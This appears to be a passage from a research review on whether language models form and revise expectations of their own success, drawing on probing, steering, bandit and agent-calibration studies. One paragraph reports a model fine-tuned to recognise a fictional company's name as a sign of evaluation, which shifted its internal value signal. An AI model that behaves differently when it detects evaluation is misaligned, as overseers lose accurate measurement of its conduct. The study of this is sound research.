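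The two groups' results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. A model can often see for itself that a program is faulty, so the score adds little. The reward has a large effect when the model cannot work out the answer by itself, such as the text of an unseen abstract or the meaning of "label5". Song's group also mostly used larger models and, in some tasks, gave a reward for each step. Kwon's group tested no model known to exceed 100 billion parameters. When it replaced the numbers in ScienceWorld with words such as "failure" and "partial success", inverting the words did hurt performance, so the model may have had trouble reading the numbers.

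Stronger models use feedback but depend on it less. In *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement*, Tu, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, up to 20 rounds per problem. On AIME problems, accuracy was 84.6 percent when the harness reported whether each answer was right and 74.1 percent with no feedback, for about the same number of tokens. A model could achieve this by ruling out wrong answers and repeating a right one, which requires no estimate of value. When false feedback called every answer correct, the older o4-mini scored 73 percent, down from 91 percent when it judged its own answers. GPT-5 mini fell only from 93 to 90 percent, possibly because it was better able to check its own work and so had less reason to trust the feedback.

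### Failures that make repetition more likely

A failed attempt in a language model's context can make the model more likely to repeat it, whereas in animals non-reward eventually weakens a response. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied six small models, of at most 1.7 billion parameters, as they made tool calls and repaired programs. After a call failed and the harness marked it as failed, the probability of repeating it, among a fixed set of candidates, rose from 0.06 to 0.54. The wording of the failed call accounted for 83 percent of the increase, and an instruction not to repeat the call made no difference.

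Larger models have a milder form of the problem. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that failed attempts in the context lowered the performance of 11 models by 10 to 20 percent on reasoning tasks. The new errors resembled the old ones in structure, and telling the model that the earlier attempts were wrong did not remove the effect. The Kwon group saw the same effect with Qwen, which still reproduced an earlier program 27 percent of the time when the group set every reward to zero. The rate fell to 12 percent when the group replaced the programs with a written summary of what had gone wrong.

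A coding agent that tries nearly the same fix ten times might have a high expectation of success that failure has not yet lowered, or it might be continuing a text in which that fix has now appeared ten times. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) cites earlier work by Schmied and colleagues on frequency bias, their term for models' tendency to repeat the action that appears most often in the context. In a bandit task, this bias can look like learning, because a model that finds a good option early and keeps repeating it behaves as if it had learned the option's value.

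### Exploration and the expected scale of reward

An agent has to try several options to learn which is best. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) found that GPT-4 often settled early on a worse option unless the prompt included an instruction to explore. Among small models, larger ones do not always do better. In *TextBandit* (2025), a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters chose the best option 89 percent of the time, while one with 8 billion did so only 38 percent of the time.

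*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) showed that the names of the options can strongly affect how well models choose between them. It compared three recent models with UCB1, a standard algorithm that favors options it has rarely tried. It measured regret, which is 0 for always picking the best option and 1 for always picking the worst. When each option had a fixed reward and a random string as its name, UCB1's regret was 0.15. Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did about as well, and OLMo-3.1 did worse. When the worst option was named "Highest" and the best "Lowest", Qwen's regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90, depending on the story around the task, while Gemini's stayed below 0.3. The harness also helped the models do well with neutral names by putting the average reward so far into the prompt, so they did not need to work it out themselves.

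The same experiments offer weak evidence that models expect a certain level of reward. The models explored far more when the payoffs were −25, −50 and −75 than when they were 75, 50 and 25, although the spacing is the same. Austin and colleagues suggest that models judge a reward against a scale that pretraining has led them to expect, on which negative numbers are bad. A first payoff of −25 would then be lower than expected. But this reference point comes from the conventions of written language, and an expectancy in Amsel's sense has to change with experience. Other bandit experiments, which test whether models value an option relative to its alternatives, come closer to testing for that kind of expectancy.

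Written reasoning helps models draw conclusions from what they have seen more than it helps them decide what to look at. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which one of four buttons lit up red 90 percent of the time and the others 50 percent. The player could press buttons for up to 15 rounds and then had to name the biased one. Extended reasoning reduced the losses from misusing the evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but reduced those from pressing uninformative buttons by only 3.0. Several models matched people at using the evidence, but all were worse at gathering it.

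### Why good choices do not prove an expectation

Suppose the context shows that option A gave rewards of 60 and then 80, while option B gave 30 and then 50. One model averages the rewards, so its activations contain an estimate of about 70 for A before it chooses. Another finds the largest number in the record and copies the letter next to it. Both choose A. If A now gives 40, that is 30 below the first model's estimate, but the second model has no estimate to compare it with. Every experiment described here measured choices or the quality of answers, and reward-sensitive choices alone don't show which kind of model made them.

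Song and colleagues examined the attention heads of Qwen3-32B, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. They set the rewards of past attempts to 1 or 10 at random. Attention to an attempt correlated with its reward in 597 of 2,048 heads, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Some of these heads attended more to attempts with high rewards and others more to attempts with low ones. The rewards clearly affect the model's attention, but a model that only looked up the best example would also need such heads, so the result doesn't show whether Qwen3-32B does more than that.

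A model could recompute an estimate of the coming reward from the whole record in its context at every step. If the estimate changed with that record, it would qualify as an expectancy, just as a stored one would. To detect it, researchers have to find the estimate before the outcome arrives, or show that the same outcome has different effects after different histories. Other researchers have found TD-like signals in Llama's activations, which is a step in this direction.

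## Internal estimates of expected success

Probes can often predict from a language model's activations whether its next answer will be right. A successful prediction does not show that the model expects anything. Long problems tend to be hard, for example, so a probe that picks up only the length of the prompt will predict failure better than chance. To count as an expectancy, a readable quantity should meet three criteria:

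- It is about the system's own outcome. A state that stands for how hard a problem is for people in general, or for whether a sentence is true, is about something else.
- It exists before the outcome. For a coding agent, the outcome is the test report, so an estimate that forms while the agent writes the code is still early enough.
- The system uses it, so that changing the quantity changes behavior, such as how long the agent stays with an approach.

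Researchers also have to rule out other quantities that predict success:

| Quantity | Why it predicts success | How to separate it from an expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty | Most solvers fail at hard tasks | Look at tasks that the model solves and others fail, or the reverse |
| Truth of a statement | A right answer is a true statement | Compare wrong answers that the model accepts with right ones that it rejects |
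| Prompt length | Longer problems tend to be harder | Remove from the activations whatever length can predict |

An expectancy must also change with experience. Most of the experiments described here use unrelated problems, each in a fresh context, so they do not test this.

### Predictions before the first token

The probes in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* read activations at the last few tokens of the prompt. For problems from the AMC, a mathematics competition for secondary school students, the researchers trained probes to predict human difficulty and the model's own success rate. Human difficulty is a score based on how students had done on each problem. Success rate is the share of the model's sampled answers that were right, so a model that solves a problem in 35 of 50 attempts has a success rate of 0.7.

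The table gives rank correlations between predicted and true values. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rank the problems in exactly the right order, and 0 means no relation. GPT-OSS-20B is an open OpenAI model with an adjustable amount of reasoning.

| Model | Human difficulty, from probe | Own success, from probe | Own success, from words in prompt | Own success, from prompt length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
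| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

How difficult humans find a problem is easier to decode from the model's activations than whether the model will solve it. The two are distinct, though, because the probe for the model's success was better than the students' results at predicting which problems GPT-OSS would fail.

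The signal was harder to read when the model was set to reason for longer. On other mathematics problems, going from low to high reasoning raised GPT-OSS's accuracy from 86.6 to 92.0 percent but lowered the linear probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network still reached 0.76, so some of the information may have remained in a form that a linear probe misses. The outcome of long reasoning also depends on thousands of tokens that the model has not yet written. An estimate could form during the reasoning, which the researchers did not test. GPT-OSS also reasoned for longer on problems that students found hard, even when it could solve them reliably, so longer reasoning is poor evidence that a model expects to fail.

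Simple baselines sometimes predict success better than the linear probe. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, prompt length predicted success with an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.68 for the probe. For a version of DeepSeek-R1 on coding problems, the words in the prompt were a slightly better predictor than the probe.

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, controlled for prompt length. Qwen3-4B wrote programs for 444 coding tasks and passed the tests on 40 percent of them at the first attempt. A probe on the activations at the last prompt token predicted which programs would pass with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. Di Cicco then used linear regression to predict each of the 2,560 activation values from prompt length and subtracted the predictions. The probe still reached 0.842, so length explains little of its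 success. But the tasks varied in difficulty, and the study did not similarly control for that, so the probe may have been detecting hard problems.

Of the 266 programs that failed, only 20 passed after up to four repair attempts. An accurate estimate of success would therefore drop sharply after the first failed test.

A classifier that reads the problem's text is a stronger baseline than length, because it can use topic and wording. *Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Chechik and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three sets of mathematics problems, with examples chosen so that half of the solutions were right. Before the model generated its first token, probes predicted success with 60 to 76.4 percent accuracy. BERT, an older language model trained on the problem text alone, reached 53.5 to 69.1 percent. The probes were more accurate in all six comparisons, but only by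 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points, so most of what they predicted was also predictable from the wording of the problem.

Reading more of the solution did not always improve predictions of success. On Llama's Olympiad problems, prediction accuracy was 76.4 percent before the first token and 75.9 percent after the last. The early signal probably does not come from an answer the model has already found. When the researchers stopped Llama halfway through these problems and asked for its answer, it matched the final one in only 28 of 100 cases. However, the interruption itself was disruptive, since the answers matched in only 57 cases even when the reasoning was almost complete.

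### Whether the estimate is about the model itself

The AMC results separate a model's success from how hard the questions are for humans, but not from how hard they are for language models in general. If a model has an estimate of its own success, its activations should predict that success better than another model's activations do. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Across the full set of questions, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage.

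This comparison is flawed because pairs of models both succeeded or both failed on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of mathematics problems. A probe on Gemma could therefore predict Qwen's success by predicting Gemma's. Ashuach and colleagues repeated the test using only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The model's own activations now did better in all nine comparisons on factual questions, but they still had no advantage on mathematics problems.

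The factual advantage was small, about 5 percent of the gap between the best outside probe's score and a perfect one. On one set of trivia questions, the AUROC was roughly 0.53 with Gemma's own activations and 0.50 with another model's. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because each model has memorized different facts.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports a similar result for larger models that judged finished answers. After fine-tuning for the task, Qwen2.5-72B predicted the correctness of Llama3-70B's answers better than Llama3-70B did.

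These results weaken the evidence from mathematics, where a model that represented only the type of problem would produce the same probe results as one that represented its own chances of success. They do not rule out an expectancy, since a runner can have an expectation about her time even if her coach predicts it equally well.

### Expected success and actual success

Expectations can be wrong, so a probe for expectancy should track what an animal or model expects, whether or not it happens. If a rat runs to an empty box expecting food, the probe should detect that expectation. Researchers usually train success probes on whether the model's answers are correct, so it is unclear whether the probes detect correctness or the model's own estimate of it.

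Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated whether an answer is correct from whether the model judges it correct. Lu had four models with up to 14 billion parameters answer mathematics and film questions, then asked each model in a separate prompt whether its answer was correct. In one example, the model gave 14 × 14 as 197 and put the probability that this was correct at 0.86. Lu kept only confident judgments and sorted the answers by whether they were right and whether the model accepted them. The activations used for probing came from the last token of the answer, before the model saw the question about correctness.

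From the average activations for each type of answer, Lu calculated a direction for the model's judgment:

judgment = ½ [(right, accepted − right, rejected) + (wrong, accepted − wrong, rejected)]

The direction for actual correctness is the same calculation with the two labels exchanged:

correctness = ½ [(right, accepted − wrong, accepted) + (right, rejected − wrong, rejected)]

Lu fitted both directions on one subject and tested them on the other, using only wrong answers that the model accepted and right answers that it rejected. The judgment direction identified the accepted answers with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness direction scored between 0.17 and 0.44, worse than chance, because it ranked the accepted wrong answers above the rejected right ones. A standard direction that Lu computed from the correctness labels alone also ranked them in this order for every model.

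A probe for correctness may therefore detect how favorably the model judges its answer. Such a signal would be less useful for finding errors but closer to an expectancy. The evidence is limited because Lu selected cases of confident disagreement, and a model may accept an answer because it has committed to it or because the answer is fluently worded.

### The value axis

The studies so far looked for an estimate at one point, such as the end of the prompt or the end of the answer. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for one that changes as the model writes. They called it value, after the quantity in reinforcement learning, and defined it as the likelihood that the current strategy will achieve the model's goals. To find it, they used a guessing game:

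1. The player receives a paragraph and has to rewrite it to satisfy a hidden criterion, such as containing a dash or naming a musical instrument.
2. The reply to each rewrite is +1 if it satisfies the criterion and −1 if it does not.
3. After a +1 or five failed attempts, the player receives a new paragraph. The criterion stays the same.
4. At some point between the second and sixth paragraphs, the player discovers the criterion. It then satisfies it on the first attempt every time.

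Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 300 games in the style of Qwen3-8B, the model under study, using 50 criteria. This let the researchers choose when the discovery happened. They then recorded Qwen's activations on this text rather than on games Qwen had played.

The axis comes from the first paragraph after the discovery. Suppose that the criterion is a dash and the player writes "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it." Before the dash, the sentence has not yet earned its reward, and after the dash it has. The axis is the difference between the average activations on the two sides:

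v = average over games of (mean activation after − mean activation before)

They estimated the value of a new text by averaging, across its tokens, the cosine similarity between v and the activations. This similarity is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

On 25 new criteria, the axis distinguished tokens after the criterion from tokens before it with an AUROC above 0.95. The tokens after the criterion always come later in the paragraph, so a direction that tracked position in the text could also score well. The experiments on other tasks are better evidence.

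Jiang and colleagues had Qwen solve 455 AIME problems, then asked it whether each answer was correct. Value just before the reply distinguished the answers that Qwen mostly endorsed from the rest with an AUROC above 0.75. In a larger sample of 4,550 solutions, about a third contained a backtracking phrase such as "Wait" or "Let me reconsider". These solutions had lower value on average than the others at the same point in the text, and their value dropped sharply just before the phrase.

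They also showed Qwen correct and corrupted versions of 225 programs. Value was generally higher for the correct versions. The difference was largest when the researchers shuffled the lines (1.05 standard deviations) or shortened the variable names to single letters (0.69). Renaming variables does not stop a program from working, so the axis seems to respond partly to how orderly or familiar the code looks. Versions with logical bugs, which do make tests fail, were harder to distinguish from the correct ones.

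Steering changed the same behaviors in both directions:

| Behavior | Toward high value | Toward low value |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts that a partial solution will succeed | More often | Less often |
| Writes backtracking phrases | Less often | More often |
| Explains its code | Fewer comments and type hints | Longer programs with rambling comments |

When Qwen was asked whether the answer would be incorrect, high-value steering made "yes" less common, so the direction does more than promote the word "yes". These results are good evidence that the axis can influence whether Qwen continues with an approach. However, the backtracking measure counts phrases, so steering might lower the count by suppressing "Wait" without making Qwen any less likely to change its approach.

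### Training a preference

Jiang and colleagues then tested whether training could change the value of an arbitrary word. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred responses more probable than rejected ones. Each of 50 copies of Qwen learned to pick its own preferred word, such as "accordion", from a list. The copies chose that word 88 percent of the time after training, up from 27 percent. To measure value, the researchers put each option in turn into the assistant's reply. The share of trials in which the preferred word had the highest value rose from 21 percent, which is close to chance, to 36.2 percent.

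The training objective did not include value, so the rise suggests that learning a preference also changed the model's internal estimate. But the difference between 88 and 36.2 percent means the axis accounts for only part of the choice. The rise also affected an unrelated coding task. When told to use their preferred word in variable names, the copies wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, as they did under high-value steering. Copies that had learned to avoid a word wrote longer programs when they had to use it.

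Training barely changed the preferred word's value in the user's list. In a sample of ten copies, the word ranked highest there in 19.3 percent of trials before training and 20.2 percent after. Steering the word's tokens in the list toward high value did not make Qwen choose it more often. In Gemma, by contrast, steering a task's description with the preference direction almost completely determined which task the model chose. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the value axis tracks the assistant's confidence in its own course, not how desirable an item is. This supports the criterion that an expectancy concerns the system's own outcome.

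### How far the value axis generalizes

Nearly all of these results come from one 8-billion-parameter model. The main exception is a 49-billion-parameter version of Nvidia's Nemotron, in which the same method also produced an axis that worked on new criteria. Other researchers had fine-tuned this model to treat any mention of a fictional company, Wood Labs, as a sign of an evaluation. After that training, value was about 0.7 standard deviations higher for prompts that mentioned Wood Labs than for ordinary prompts. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model may associate evaluations with reward, or that evaluations may have clearer criteria for success.

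They also acknowledge that there are many reasonable ways to construct a value axis and that theirs may include features peculiar to the guessing game. The direction makes a mixed set of words more probable, including Chinese words for "bonus points" and "figure out a way", but the top two mean "other issues" and "omission".

The study does not establish whether the axis originates in pretraining or post-training, but post-training clearly affects which text has a high value on it. Among real user prompts, Qwen's value was highest for narrow requests to extract information from a text and lowest for open-ended or politically sensitive questions, such as whether Taiwan is part of China. The base model, which had only been pretrained, did not show this pattern. Fine-tuning on mathematics or science questions also raised the value of correct answers to new questions of the same kind, but not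 to questions from another benchmark. An estimate of competence would behave this way, but fine-tuning also makes such answers more probable as text, which alone could raise the value.

The mechanism could still predate the training that shapes it. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Ward and colleagues that found directions for backtracking already present in base models. Post-training seems mainly to reshape and use such directions. It is unknown whether the same holds for directions that represent value.

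### Estimates that models use, and estimates that they do not

The decision whether to answer a question at all is a good test of whether a model uses its estimate. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers. They took its probability for the chosen answer, adjusted to match its real accuracy, as its confidence. They then presented the same questions with a fifth option, to decline, and modeled the result as

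P(decline) = σ(β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × difficulty)

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Difficulty was measured by how often GPT-4o answered the question correctly over 20 runs with the options in different orders. GPT-4o declined 57 percent of the questions. It was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of about 77 percent, and another 10 points of confidence made it about 12 points less likely to decline. In a model that also included features of the question's text, the effect of confidence was about ten times that of difficulty. GPT-4o's behavior therefore followed its confidence on the particular occasion more closely than its usual success on the question.

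Kumaran and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 27B from low to high confidence. The share of questions it declined fell from 66.5 to 7.0 percent, while its accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2 to 53.7 percent. This is a large causal effect, but the steering direction was partly built to produce it. They derived the direction by comparing questions on which Gemma's confidence in its best answer far exceeded its probability of declining with questions on which the margin was small. The direction could therefore contain a tendency to decline as well as an estimate of success.

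Other experiments found an estimate that did not help the model. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The probe identified wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.95. After the first reasoning step, it reached 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that read the text of that step. Yet the model's stated confidence was nearly the same for wrong solutions (4.55 out of 5) as for right ones (4.87).

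Yuan and colleagues tried to use this signal to improve the answers. Steering raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and asking the model to try again lowered it by 3. Replacing the model's activations with those from a correct solution reduced accuracy from 65 to 35 percent. They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal".

One of their results suggests that the signal mostly reflects the problem rather than the particular attempt. When they used the probe to choose among 12 attempts, 62 percent of the chosen answers were right, compared with 56 percent for a random choice and 75 percent for a majority vote. At least one attempt was right on 88 percent of the problems, so a probe that could reliably identify a correct attempt would have done much better.

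Yuan and colleagues steered with the probe's own coefficients, which may be another direction that works better for reading than for steering. The reverse occurred in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), where the difference between Gemma's average activations for true and false statements barely separated the two (AUROC 0.596), but steering along it still changed behavior. Jiang and colleagues also built the value axis from a difference of averages, so successful steering along it does not prove that it measures value accurately.

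*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) searched more widely for directions in looped language models, which run activations through the same layers several times. It tested seven kinds of steering, including three with trained components. None consistently changed the rate of correct answers on new questions, though the evaluations were small.

Models can even fail to use information about the answer itself. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a task with competing candidate answers in which a probe recovered the right answer in 74 percent of the cases the model got wrong.

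Accuracy is the wrong measure of whether a model uses an expectancy. A student who expects to fail an exam does not learn the material by becoming more confident. The expectation is more likely to affect whether the student keeps working, checks an answer or leaves a question blank. Jiang's and Kumaran's groups measured behavior of this kind and found effects, while the failed interventions were attempts to correct wrong answers. A fairer test of whether Yuan's error signal works as an expectation would be to steer a model with it and then let the model stop or ask for help.

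## Whether expectations change with experience of success and failure

In Amsel's theory, a rat's expectancy comes from its earlier trials. The probing experiments mostly gave models unrelated problems in fresh contexts, so the estimates they found might have been fixed before the task began. Such an estimate, called a prior, can come from training, which may have taught the model what kinds of problem it usually solves. A revision is a change in the estimate caused by successes and failures in the context.

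Bayesian inference gives a standard for how large a revision should be. Suppose an agent starts with a probability of success of 0.8 and holds it as firmly as if it had already seen 8 successes in 10 trials. After s successes in n new trials, its estimate is

estimate = (8 + s) / (10 + n)

Five failures in a row lower the estimate to 8/15, or about 0.53. If the agent's prior had carried the weight of 100 trials, the same failures would have lowered the estimate only to 80/105, or about 0.76. A sixth failure would then produce an error of −0.76, almost as large as the first. A small revision can therefore come from a firm prior, though a very firm prior is hard to distinguish from an estimate that never changes.

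Language models tend to overestimate their chance of success before they start a task. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models, before they took any action, to estimate their chance of completing tasks in a computer terminal. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its rate by 38 and 41 points. All the models lowered their predictions for the harder benchmark, but by less than their success rates fell.

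### Nine contracts

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested revision by casting models as software contractors:

1. The model reads a programming task that pays $1 for a correct program and costs $1 for an incorrect one.
2. It states its probability of success and accepts or declines the contract.
3. If it accepts, it writes the program and learns whether the program passed.
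4. It receives the next contract, with all the earlier ones still in its context, until it has seen nine.

The experimenters used only tasks that every model had solved or every model had failed. They ran all 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so a model that accepted every contract would break even on average.

GPT-4.1's stated probability of success and acceptance rate hardly changed over the nine contracts. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of them, although its stated probability had fallen much less. It did not get better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, so its profits rose mainly because it took fewer risks. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience. Every model's average stated probability stayed above 0.5, even though half of the tasks were unsolvable.

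An agent can learn sensibly and still keep its estimate above 0.5. If it started with the 0.8 prior, weighted as ten trials, and accepted every contract, it would have seen four successes and four failures, on average, before the ninth. Its estimate would then be (8 + 4)/(10 + 8), or about 0.67. GPT-4.1's nearly constant estimate would require a much stronger prior.

The results are harder to interpret because the instructions told the model that accepting a contract and failing "indicates that you were overconfident" and that it should be more judicious. A model could comply by declining more contracts without lowering its estimate of its chances of success. The reported curves also average over histories with more and fewer successes. Comparing ninth contracts that followed mostly failures with those that followed mostly successes would show more directly whether the outcomes caused the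 change.

People seem to revise their expectations more readily than chatbots do. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* compared people with several chatbots on tasks such as answering trivia questions and identifying drawings. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, people who predicted 18 correct answers and got 15 would typically estimate about 16 afterwards. The chatbots were about as accurate as people overall, but they did not consistently update their estimates after doing the task.

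### Estimates during a long task

An agent working on a long task also gets evidence before the final outcome, such as error messages and partial results. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues had ten models try to fix 499 problems in real software projects, taken from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, and estimate their probability of eventual success after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The Sonnet models' estimates rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on tasks they went on to fail, so the estimates distinguished the two fairly well at first and less well later. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

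A forecaster who uses evidence correctly cannot predict the direction of her next revision:

E[next estimate | evidence so far] = current estimate

Someone who expects to be more confident tomorrow already has reason to be more confident today. Averaged over many tasks, good estimates should therefore stay level, and estimates that start too high should fall toward the true success rate. The Sonnet models' estimates started too high and rose further, probably because more work had accumulated in the context, whether or not it was any good.

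*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) gives a cleaner example of such drift. Copies of the same model debated each other after being told that each had a 50 percent chance of winning. Their average estimate of their own chances should have stayed at 50 percent, since only one side can win, but it rose to 57 percent by the closing statements. When the models weren't told their odds, the average rose from 64 to 75 percent.

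Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found a downward drift with newer models. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, and had a separate copy of each model judge the work. Some judges read an unfinished run, while others saw only the finished code changes and the project. These are the average estimates, in percent:

| Model | After 25% of the run | After 50% | After 75% | From the finished changes | Actual success |
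|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67 | 63 | 47 | 73 | 35 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87 | 80 | 67 | 77 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58 | 37 | 17 | 61 | 27 |

The estimates fell about equally in runs that succeeded and runs that failed, so the judges were not detecting failure. They may have taken the length of an unfinished run as a sign of trouble, and their instructions asked them to look for confusion. The jump from 17 to 61 percent for Claude shows how strongly the estimate depends on which text the judge reads. Because the judges had not done the work, these results are weaker evidence about an agent's own expectation than those from SWE-bench Verified.

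Web research tasks provide better evidence that agents revise their expectations. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models, the largest of them Kimi K2.6, search for answers to difficult questions and state their confidence at every step. One question asked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent's confidence fell from 70 to 55 percent over four searches, rose to 85 percent when it opened an article about Francis Bartels, and reached 95 percent as it confirmed the answer. An expectancy should change in this way, falling when a search leads nowhere and rising when one succeeds.

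Across all runs, the agent's confidence halfway through predicted the outcome with an AUROC of only 0.60, compared with 0.85 at the end. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to agents changing their approach during a run. On one benchmark, 87 percent of runs contained a phrase such as "let me try a different approach", and the average was 8.5 changes per run. Confidence barely correlated with success before the last change, but the correlation rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 within five steps after it. The agent's earlier confidence seems to have been in approaches it later dropped. An agent might therefore have an expectation about its current approach that a failed search could disappoint, even if it has no useful estimate of its chances on the whole task.

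### Training an agent to predict its own failure

Training can improve these estimates, but the improvement may be in the prior and not in the revisions. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to write a probability of eventual success next to each action. After the attempt ended, the training program rewarded each stated probability according to the outcome, in most versions with

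reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

where c is the stated probability and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is highest when c equals the true probability. For an agent that succeeds 20 percent of the time, stating 0.2 earns 0.84 on average and stating 0.5 earns 0.75.

Training on recorded attempts raised the AUROC from 0.52 to 0.68 in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. It rose from 0.58 to 0.72 in TextWorld, a set of text adventures, and from 0.46 to 0.85 in WebShop, a simulated online store. But such a score can be high for reasons other than foresight about the attempt. Failed attempts tend to run longer, so a late step probably belongs to a failure. The agent may also recognize that a task is hard without noticing how the current attempt is going. Hathidara separated these explanations by restricting which steps to compare:

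| Steps compared | What can produce a high AUROC |
|---|---|
| Any step of a success with any step of a failure | Episode depth, task difficulty or foresight about the attempt |
| Each task's average confidence with that of other tasks | Task difficulty |
| Successful and failed attempts at the same task | Episode depth or foresight |
| The same, at the same step number | Foresight |

A predictor that used only the step number and output length scored 0.79 in ALFWorld and 0.86 in TextWorld, better than the trained agent's confidence. After Hathidara removed what these two quantities could predict, the agent's confidence still scored 0.63 in ALFWorld, 0.68 in TextWorld and 0.81 in WebShop. Before training, the corresponding scores were near chance.

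The recordings contained only one attempt per task, so separating task difficulty from foresight about a particular attempt required training on live attempts. In ALFWorld, this training raised the AUROC at the first step from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70, depending on the reward version. At that point the agent had chosen an action but received no feedback. Its ability to tell successful from failed attempts at the same task did not reliably improve. The agent had mainly learned a better prior by recognizing hard tasks from the start.

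The untrained agent shows more sign of revision. When the software always picked the most probable token, the agent reported exactly 50 percent confidence at the first step of all 64 tasks that Hathidara checked, but its average confidence over the first three steps ranked tasks by difficulty with an AUROC of 0.83. Feedback from the environment must have changed the estimates, and training then made some of this information available at the first step.

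The TextWorld results are some evidence that the agent could foresee how particular attempts would turn out. Training improved the comparison within tasks by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, but not over the whole episode. The gain at the first step cannot reflect experience of failure, because the agent had not yet received any feedback. The agent may have recognized that some first actions were worse than others.

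Past outcomes can also improve a model's estimates without changing its weights. In *Critic Experience Bank*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) stored a model's past predictions about an agent's actions, along with later judgments of whether each action had helped. Before each new prediction, the harness added similar cases to the context. With GPT-5.4 on recorded web tasks, the AUROC was 0.70, up from 0.50 when the model simply stated a probability. The average gap between stated probabilities and actual success rates fell from 0.50 to 0.18. However, the model could get much of this benefit by copying the verdict on the most similar case.

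### Stated probabilities and choices

Claude Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate fell much further than its stated probability, so the two measures seem to imply different changes in its expectation. Barkan and colleagues explain the difference by a threshold that the probability must exceed for the model to accept a contract. With equal gains and losses, an agent that cares only about average profit should accept any contract with a probability above 0.5. The models were risk-averse and required a higher probability. A model that requires 0.80 will start declining most contracts if its typical estimate falls just 5 points, from 0.83 to 0.78. Consistent with this explanation, a threshold on the stated probability predicted nearly all the models' decisions.

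This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The models wrote the probability immediately before the decision in the same reply, so they could have based the decision on that number. The analysis also fitted a separate threshold for each level of profit, so a model could fit the rule just as well if it became more cautious after losing money without lowering its expectation.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoided the first problem by asking for probabilities and decisions in separate contexts. They then tested whether the decisions helped predict outcomes better than the probabilities alone. If a stated probability includes all the model's information about the outcome, the decision should add nothing. Suppose a model gives every patient in two groups a 60 percent chance of having a disease but recommends treatment for only one group.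 If the disease turns out to be more common in that group, the decision reflected information missing from the stated probability. Yamin and colleagues found such discrepancies in medical diagnosis, but only small ones in the strongest models.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra. They asked 16 questions about each case, some requesting a probability and others a decision, and checked whether one hidden number could predict all the answers. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90 percent of the predictive power of a belief inferred from the other answers. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the same decision was presented as a bet. The cases concerned kidney disease, a game of hidden roles and the results of social science experiments, so the findings may not extend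 to a model's expectation of its own success.

Smolin and Wilder also had two models write several separate lines of reasoning about the same case. About half of the variation in the probabilities the models then gave was accounted for by which line of reasoning preceded them. The same model's expectation can therefore differ between runs, which is necessary if it depends on what happened in each run.

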